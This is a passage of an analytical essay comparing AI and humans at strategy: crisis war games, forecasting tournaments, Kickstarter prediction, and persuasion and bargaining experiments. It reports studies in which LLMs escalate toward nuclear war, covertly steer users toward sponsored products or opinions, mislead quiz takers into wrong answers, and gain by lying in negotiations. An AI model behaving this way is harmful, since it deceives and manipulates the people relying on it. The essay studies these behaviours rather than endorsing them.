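The AI that played Russia in the NATO game avoided open conflict, while the models in Payne's game reached nuclear war or the brink of it almost every time. The two games used different models, but their rules differed even more. The prompt in the NATO game required the AI to subtract points for the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home, whereas Payne's program awarded territory to the side that escalated further. In both games, the AI's behaviour roughly matched what the scoring rewarded.

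A simulation's designer has to decide what counts as winning, which real governments often dispute, and that decision can change which player ranks as the better strategist. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models and Claude won every one, but someone who thinks nuclear war is the worst outcome would rank GPT-5.2's play above Claude's.

Research in this field mostly aims to describe how models behave. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) aims to evaluate their "tendencies", and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says that showing they mirror human leaders or states is not its primary aim. Such descriptions are useful to a government considering whether to consult an LLM in a crisis, because it needs to know whether mentioning a deadline will change the advice. They don't show whether the advice is better than a good ambassador's.

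Beating another model in a simulated crisis doesn't show that an AI could outmanoeuvre people. Claude won every game without a deadline, but its advantage didn't carry over to scenarios with deadlines, even in the same simulation and against the same two opponents. A foreign minister differs from GPT-5.2 far more than these scenarios differ from each other. The minister can telephone the other side, ask for more time, consult a parliament or offer something that isn't on a list of options.

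### Strategy at machine speed

AI could change how states compete even if it never becomes the better strategist. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) imagines a future in which governments pursue their interests through AI models that mostly play against other governments' models. He tried out scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, letting them react to one another's moves and then discuss the results. He calls this evidence anecdotal and presents his conclusions as hypotheses.

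Mazarr expects strategy to become a continuous exchange in which AI agents make dozens of moves a day, probing for any advantage. His experiments suggest that even models that understand the risk of escalation can fall into a spiral of moves and countermoves. Leaders might see this happening and still be afraid to step in, because taking back control would mean slowing down while the other side's AI kept going.

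At 36 moves a day, a crisis as long as the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would contain 468 moves. The recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers lasted 43 hours in total, which would give them roughly five and a half minutes to discuss each move. In 1962 they had time to argue for days over whether to bomb Cuba, and the president rejected the air strike that some of them wanted.

Payne's games include an example of how such an exchange could go wrong. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. People might clear up such a misunderstanding with a telephone call, if someone noticed it before another dozen moves followed.

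AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no politician would let a machine make the most important decision of their life, or blindly follow its advice against their own judgement. Mazarr agrees that leaders may never hand over strategy completely, but he points to evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people faced with tiring and uncertain problems let an AI do the thinking. A president could keep sole authority over a nuclear launch and still leave hundreds of smaller decisions about patrols, sanctions and cyberattacks to AI agents. By the time the president had to decide whether to launch, those smaller decisions might have left few good options.

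## Tournaments in forecasting real events

Forecasts of real events can be checked against what happens, unlike a model's moves in a simulated crisis, which have no real outcome. If someone forecasts that two governments will sign a treaty by 31 December, anyone can look up the answer in January.

According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Without a common score, each could keep claiming to be right. In a forecasting tournament, everyone gets the same precise questions before the answers exist, and all forecasts are scored in the same way. An AI can't have read the answers in its training text. This makes forecasting the cleanest test of AI outside games, though it measures only one of the skills a strategist needs.

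### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a bold forecaster gives a 90% chance to an interest rate cut, 20% to the fall of a government and 60% to a ceasefire, and only the rate cut happens. That forecaster scores 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.137. A cautious forecaster who said 70%, 40% and 50% scores 0.09, 0.16 and 0.25, an average of 0.167. The bold forecaster has the better (lower) average despite being further off about the ceasefire.

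Everybody gets a good Brier score on easy questions, so scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, unless someone adjusts for difficulty.

### Level with superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest between AI systems, which are also compared with human superforecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and reports of armed clashes. The rest are "market questions", which come from websites where people bet on or forecast events.

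In July 2026 the contest's organisers announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts, and has another LLM weigh their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

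On market questions alone, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute considers these questions the better test in some ways, because they often call for judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up many past figures, which suits an LLM. AI had drawn level with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them in a preliminary table by July.

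The human forecasts in this comparison are few and old. In *The Copier Line*, a detailed analysis of the contest's data, Dominus (2026) reports that 39 superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, only 57 of their 90 market questions had an answer. The AI systems answered other questions later, so the organisers have to adjust for difficulty. For market questions, they subtract the score that the market price would have earned. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Cassi's system had a difference of −0.0220 on its own questions. The margins of error overlap almost completely, running from −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters and from −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi.

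Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within days in *Not So Fast* that the organisers were comparing AI systems that keep improving with people who had stopped competing two years earlier. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment cites trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

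The contest uses the median of all 39 forecasts, which already corrects many individual mistakes. But taking a median doesn't let one forecaster show the others a fact they missed, as a discussion would. The organisers made some of these points themselves. They warned that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, called the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance", and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

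Good Judgment also criticised the questions. One market question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. A system can get that right by studying football statistics, and its success would be weak evidence of how it would judge a rival government's intentions.

### Do the systems forecast, or copy the market?

For each market question, ForecastBench shows the forecaster the market's price ten days before forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents on the dollar amounts to a 36% forecast, so a system could do quite well by repeating the price. Good Judgment pointed out that the forecasts of an earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

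Dominus calculated that a forecaster who only copied the displayed price would have scored 70.9 on ForecastBench in August 2026. The benchmark converts an adjusted Brier score B into an index, 100 × (1 − √B), on which higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, but three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored 70.9 or lower.

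The organisers' own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored higher still.

Dominus then compared 527 entries with a harder standard, the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price in their instructions. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each looks better than the market if tested alone. Dominus considers testing them alone fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which became famous because it had come top on largely the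 same questions.

Copying market prices can't explain why Cassi's system scored higher than the superforecasters, because they saw the prices too. One of them wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would end up near the market, so a forecast close to the price isn't proof of copying.

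The organisers had already disclosed that seeing the market price helps models, and they publish a separate ranking that excludes models shown it. They told Dominus that the price is a suitable standard for systems that can use search and other tools.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the central bank cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters were certain of a cut, the market-implied chance was in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast fell below 90% for a time. This is one favourable example from a company that sells superforecasts, and a correct forecast at 100% improves a Brier score by less than 0.01 over one at 92%.

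A system that forecasts well only when it can start from a good market price would be little use to a strategist on questions that have no market. Markets publish odds on interest rates and elections, but a foreign minister can't look up the odds that a particular ally would leave a coalition if offered a secret trade deal.

### Ten professionals against the ten best bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct contest. Its *FutureEval* (2026) describes tournaments, held every four months, in which developers enter AI forecasters ("bots") to compete for $50,000 in prizes. A team of professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answers some of the same questions.

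In the spring 2026 tournament, the professionals and bots were scored on the same 99 questions, including how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares before 15 March. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, so they had the teamwork that Good Judgment found missing from ForecastBench. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus gave its own bots a summary of the news but no market price, although a bot that searches the web may find one.

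Metaculus combines the ten best bots into a team, choosing them by their results on other questions. It then scores the two teams against each other with

100 × ln(b/h)

where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the professionals gave. (Questions about quantities use a similar formula.) If the bots gave 60% and the professionals 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.75), or about −29. Zero means the teams did equally well. The last column of the table translates each average into the forecast the bots would have given to the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 70%.

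| Tournament | Bots' average score | Clear win for the professionals? | Bots' equivalent of a 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 70% |

The latest figures are in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, luck would give one side or the other a lead at least that large 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935).

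Either team could still have a modest real advantage that this tournament was too small to detect. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, and a six-point lead is the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and giving it 66%.

The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Luck affects these rankings more than it affects the team result, because among hundreds of competitors a few will have an unusually good season. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. This was far worse than the team of the ten best bots, because the weaker bots made the combined forecasts less accurate.

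Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) covers the spring tournament, in which the team of professionals did better than the team of bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won. The bots were ahead on questions with a numerical answer and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. These groups of questions were small, so the pattern may not last.

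Better models account for only part of the bots' improvement. Metaculus also runs simple bots that give a single LLM a standard prompt, and in earlier tournaments these often finished near the top. One came second as late as mid-2025, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th. Software that guides a model through its research now makes a much bigger difference, and Metaculus estimates that a good version helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

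Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition of about fifty questions that is open to everyone. Humans came first and second in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer cup still under way, a bot called laertes was in the lead:

| Place on 20 August 2026 | Forecaster | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel (human) | 621 |
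| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus (human) | 588 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places partway through the summer cup. Metaculus users had earlier put the chance of a bot winning it at only 15%. But with fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the standings. Only two of the ten people who led in spring were in the top ten by then, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these standings to exhibition results. A year earlier he had written that LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

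He attributes the change mainly to research. An LLM can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. He still thinks AI has worse judgement than people, but he now believes judgement matters less than he thought, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do.

### Picking the ventures that will raise most money

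Most tournament questions have little to do with business. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested a task closer to an investor's work. Three business school researchers asked LLMs and people which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. They collected all the forecasts over three days in the autumn of 2025, while the fundraising was still going on, and put them in a public archive before anyone knew the results.

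Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words. These left out the project's name, the amount raised so far and the public's comments, so there was no market price to copy. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, with the order reversed the second time to cancel out any preference for whichever came first. The 30 projects made 435 pairs, so each model made 870 comparisons. The number of comparisons a project won determined its rank.

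A group of 346 managers split the same 870 comparisons, each making three. Three investors with MBA training also ranked all 30 projects on paper, without software, while being filmed.

The main measure was the rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the real one, about 0 for a random order and −1 for a reversed one. When there are no ties, it equals

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

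where n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual place. If a forecaster ranks four projects correctly except for swapping the first two, Σd² is 1 + 1 = 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of possible money in its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
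| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column compares the total raised by each forecaster's top five picks with the total raised by the five most successful projects. An investor may care more about this than about the whole ranking, because the projects raised anything from $10 to $481,926. On this measure the managers did as well as many of the best models. They identified the few big successes, and their mistakes were mainly in ordering the mediocre projects.

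Several models had correlations above 0.60, so Gemini's result wasn't a fluke. But Anthropic's Claude models, which are also leading models, came near the bottom of the LLMs. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, this time without people. The correlations were slightly lower, and many of the same models did best.

Averaging the best investor's ranking with that of Gemini, the best model, gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's own 0.74. But the investor and Gemini never worked together, so this shows only that averaging a good ranking with a worse one is a poor idea. An investor who read Gemini's reasons and changed its ranking of two or three projects might have done better than either did alone.

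The human competition was too weak to show that AI is better than the best people at this task. The managers earned $7.50 each plus a small chance of a bonus, and had probably never forecast crowdfunding before. The three investors were MBA students or recent graduates. Unlike superforecasters and Metaculus's professionals, none of the participants had a tested record of accurate forecasts. With only 30 projects, even the gap between Gemini and the best investor is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063).

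The conditions may also have favoured the models. Everyone read summaries written by an LLM, GPT-5, whereas an investor would normally watch the video, look up the founders and perhaps telephone them. The experiment is good evidence that an LLM can sort a large number of proposals better than an ordinary manager can. Csaszar and colleagues stop short of calling it strategy's equivalent of Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, partly because nobody knows who the best human business forecaster is.

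### Why a strategist needs a different kind of forecast

A government that knows there is a 30% chance of war next year also needs conditional forecasts of the risk under each possible response to decide what to do. Tournament organisers have rarely asked for these.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute ran an early test of conditional questions about a year before. The AIs of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters at such questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average clever person. The institute was preparing a new test.

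Even an accurate conditional forecast can give bad advice. Suppose that relations with a neighbour are tense in half of all years and calm in the other half. The government imposes sanctions in 80% of tense years and 20% of calm ones, and sanctions always reduce the risk of war by a fifth:

| | Risk of war with sanctions | Risk of war without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Tense year | 40% | 50% |
| Calm year | 4% | 5% |

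Someone who learns only that the government has imposed sanctions should infer that the year is probably tense. The correct conditional forecast of war is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 4%, or about 33%. Without sanctions, it is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. A minister who compared the two forecasts would conclude that sanctions more than double the risk of war, even though they reduce it.

The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen with and without sanctions when everything else is the same. Alexander explains that a forecaster can approximate this by combining many conditional forecasts. In this case, separate forecasts for tense and calm years are enough. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, which would exhaust a human team but take an AI only some computing time. At least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has studied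 how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters, and in foreign policy the crucial factor may be an unrecorded conversation.

Testing causal forecasts is difficult because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute addresses this by using Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. A researcher can save a game and play on from that point many times, with and without a change to a single decision. If a city falls in 60 of 100 games without a wall and in 35 of 100 with one, the wall lowered the risk by about 25 percentage points. The researcher can then score an AI's forecast against that figure.

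Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but hopes that accuracy will drop by a similar amount in both as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal. Freeciv could then give a rough idea of the size of the drop. This may be too optimistic. Freeciv's rules are the same in every replay, and a forecaster can learn most of what causes what from the manual. But a minister has to work out whether sanctions will frighten a hostile government or help it rally support, and experts on that country may disagree.

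An opponent can also respond to the plan itself. Gemini's forecasts didn't change how Kickstarter backers behaved, and Csaszar and colleagues say their experiment leaves out rivals' reactions, among other things. A state that expects sanctions may stockpile goods or find other buyers before they begin. A forecast of the sanctions' effect then has to include what the other side expects, as in Diplomacy or poker.

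AI's greatest advantage here may be price. In July 2026, FutureSearch, another forecasting company, could already answer a question in five minutes for $8, as Alexander found in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. De Neufville thinks a single probability doesn't help decision-makers much, because they need to explore many alternatives and understand what would make each outcome more likely. At $8 a question, a government could compare a thousand plans for $8,000.

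But a government that chooses the most promising of a thousand plans will tend to choose one that the AI has overrated. Suppose every plan really has a 50% chance of success, and the AI's estimates are typically wrong by ten percentage points in either direction. The plan that looks best will appear to have a chance of about 82%, only because the AI overestimated it the most. More accurate forecasts reduce this problem, as does checking the leading plans again by a different method. Tournaments don't measure it because their organisers choose the questions.

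Tournaments also give little information about how well forecasters judge unlikely events, on which strategies often depend. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. One estimated 1% and the other 2.2%. The second estimate makes a campaign for such a treaty look more than twice as promising to someone deciding whether to spend millions on it. If no treaty comes, the forecasters' Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0005, a difference too small to affect any ranking.

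Both people and AI have forecast badly when the world was changing quickly. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Alexander lists this among several forecasts that underestimated AI. One such miss could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters rely too heavily on the past. An AI that does this would be least reliable at the start of a new kind of conflict, when a government would most need its forecasts.

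### How Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction stands

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events has held so far. Metaculus's professional forecasters, working as a team, were still very slightly ahead of AI in summer 2026. ForecastBench's organisers say that AI and human forecasters are at parity, and the AI lead over superforecasters that attracted the most attention could easily be luck.

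The field has nevertheless moved a long way towards their critics' position. In mid-2025 the professionals led the bots by 20 points, but a year later that lead had almost disappeared. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, which is fair if it mainly means "equal". In July he had judged the two sides too close to separate, with the bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better at everything else, which includes geopolitics, the subject of the prediction.

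Even if AI matches human forecasters, that won't show whether humans are close to the limit set by irreducible error. If they are, AI should almost stop improving once it catches up, but otherwise it should pass them at about the same speed as it approached. The bots gained nearly 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and only one more by the summer. It is too early to call this slowdown a plateau, because the last change is well within the range of luck (p = 0.784) and a single season is too short to show a trend. Alexander, who considers this the best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, expected in July 2026 to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

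De Neufville notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, which goes beyond the simple tools Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. If AI-assisted people keep level with AI working alone, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction may technically hold even as unaided forecasters fall behind. The assisted forecaster is the more relevant comparison for a government facing an AI rival, since its own analysts could use the same systems.

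## Experiments in persuading and bargaining with people

Even a strategist with good forecasts usually needs other people to act. A party needs voters to turn out, and a government at war needs its allies to keep sending weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Most experiments measure something easier, such as whether a conversation changes a stated opinion by a few points or gets someone to sign a petition.

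### Changing opinions

Researchers long disagreed about whether LLMs persuade better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and others, GPT-4 debated people one to one. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time when it had personal information about its opponents.

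Personal information is probably not AI's main advantage, though. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training in persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Both mattered more than personalising the arguments or using a larger model. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods which made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

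*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with skilled humans. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included four world champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

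| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion contest with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was too small to rule out luck. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than AI.

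AI's advantage came mostly from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

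To win, AI therefore needed only to produce a lot of arguments quickly, not to understand people more deeply. Much of this advantage might disappear in a meeting, where one of the AI's replies would take about two minutes to read aloud at 150 words a minute, and the debaters would no longer have to type.

Most of the effect had also worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left AI only 1.5 points ahead.

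### Getting a hearing

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other familiar features, and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. After four weeks, they secretly told some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

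Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about one, which is within the margin of error.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten targeted users never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. But people whose interests gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else probably persuades much less than a sustained argument. The targeted users were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

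Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the hidden arguments mild, and a company that trained its model to persuade might do better. Even so, the experiment suggests that an AI can't turn its skill at argument into political power unless people pay attention to it. A government that wanted to influence another country's voters would also have to get their attention.

### Getting people to act

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act are quite different skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as signing, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one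 study and 19.7 in another.

The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques added 23.7. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Campaigns often win by getting their own supporters to vote, so this effect is still valuable to them, but it doesn't show that AI can turn opponents into helpers.

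AI also did better than professionals at raising money. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude. When people made a new decision about donating about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect.

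Chatbots can also influence what shoppers choose. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot that promoted them. Labelling the books as sponsored lowered the chatbot's figure only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. A chatbot told to hide its intentions was less effective, at 40.7%, but fewer than one in six of its users reported noticing any bias.

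A shopper steered to a different novel from the one they wanted loses very little. Participants in the experiment could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had steered were no more eager to do so than the others. When they learned about the steering, only about 5% more of them wanted the dollar. A company that controls a popular shopping assistant could still make a lot of money this way, because it would influence millions of decisions that customers don't care much about.

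### Acting against one's own interests

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest test in which being persuaded could cost people money. Participants took a quiz and earned money for correctly answering two-option questions. For each question, a partner tried to steer them towards either the right answer or the wrong one, and human partners earned money when they succeeded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got people to choose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human partners. People answering alone got 70.2% of questions right. Misleading advice from humans reduced this to 62.4%, and misleading advice from Claude reduced it by nearly twice as much, to 55.1%.

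Claude's advantage shrank as people spent more time with it. Across all questions, it began about 13 points more persuasive than the humans and lost about one point with each new question, which would leave a lead of about four points by the tenth. People who had confidently rejected one of its false claims followed its advice much less often afterwards, whereas catching a human partner in the same way made no significant difference. An AI that needed to deceive the same officials for years would probably be hampered by this loss of influence. Another model, DeepSeek v3, was better than humans at misleading people but not significantly more persuasive overall.

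The quiz takers were trying to serve their own interests but misjudged how. Persuading people to do something they know will hurt them is harder, and there is little experimental evidence about it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports that manipulative chatbots moved 233 participants' preferences towards harmful options, but it measured how people rated the options, not what they did.

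*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is already failing. It cites suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, including a fourteen-year-old's, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II and whose AI companion may have encouraged him. These cases suggest that chatbots can contribute to terrible decisions by vulnerable people. They don't show how often this happens, or whether a trained human manipulator would have had the same effect more easily, which is the comparison the prediction makes.

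None of these experiments compared AI with trained persuaders at getting people to act against their interests. AI beat trained people at changing opinions and raising small donations, and it beat untrained people at making others lose money in a quiz. Together, these results make the prediction look doubtful for small losses in text conversations, but it remains untested for serious losses, such as betraying an employer or surrendering territory. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to earlier tests, that people often give to charity voluntarily, also applies to the £1 donations.

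Barak and Edelman doubted that superior intelligence would help much with manipulation, since even a clever adult struggles to talk a child out of a toy. They seem to have underestimated how persuasive AI would be. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. But they may be right that this advantage doesn't come from intelligence, because AI lost its lead over the coached debaters once it had to write at their speed. Talking a child out of a toy is also harder than changing someone's mind about a policy, because the child wants to keep the toy, while most people have little to lose by changing their minds.

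### Bargaining for a share

An AI that bargains can offer people something in return, so it only has to get a good share of what is being divided.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students at an elite American business school negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. They measured how much each side gained compared with walking away. GPT-5 was always the buyer in 68 negotiations over the price of a property, and it took 60.3% of the total gain. If a seller would accept at least $300,000 and a buyer would pay up to $340,000, a buyer with that share of the gain would pay about $316,000, compared with $320,000 under an even split.

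GPT-5 had no such advantage over students in 40 negotiations over a job offer covering several issues. The students, who had just had a lesson on this kind of bargaining, took 53.8% of the gain, not significantly more than GPT-5. In such negotiations, the two sides can increase their total gain by each giving way on the issues that matter less to them. When two copies of GPT-5 negotiated a similar job offer with each other, they achieved 96% of the greatest possible total gain, compared with 87% for pairs of students. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved only 80%, though extra software to track the other side's preferences raised this to 90%.

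Calculating well may matter more than talking well. In a multiplayer chip-trading game described in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), GPT-4o did about as well as people. Agents that used Bayesian statistics, a method of updating probabilities as new evidence arrives, achieved 74% to 80% of the greatest possible gain, compared with 54% to 69% for GPT-4o and the people. Cicero's success at Diplomacy also seems to have come more from planning than from conversation.

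*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained with one another. Warmth was crucial to success. Dominant agents claimed more within the deals they reached, but a negotiator who pushes too hard may get no deal. A hypothetical agent that takes 60% of the gain but reaches a deal only half the time would average 30%, while a friendlier one that takes 50% and reaches a deal nine times out of ten would average 45%.

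When models bargained with one another in *PieArena*, those that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share, and those that took more tended to have a worse reputation with the LLMs judging the transcripts.

### When the other side has an AI too

In the persuasion experiments where AI did best, people heard from only one persuader, whereas voters usually hear from several. Suppose AI moves opinions by 13 points, a good debater moves them by 8, and opposing arguments cancel out. A campaign using AI would then gain 5 points against one using debaters, but nothing against one with an equally good AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power might then pass to the companies that build the models, since they could decide which positions their models will argue for.

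People could also ask their own AI whether they are being misled. The quiz takers couldn't, because Liu and colleagues banned web searches and AI tools. An adviser that checked facts would be especially useful against a persuader that relies on making many claims quickly. None of these experiments tested how much of AI's advantage would remain if people had such an adviser.

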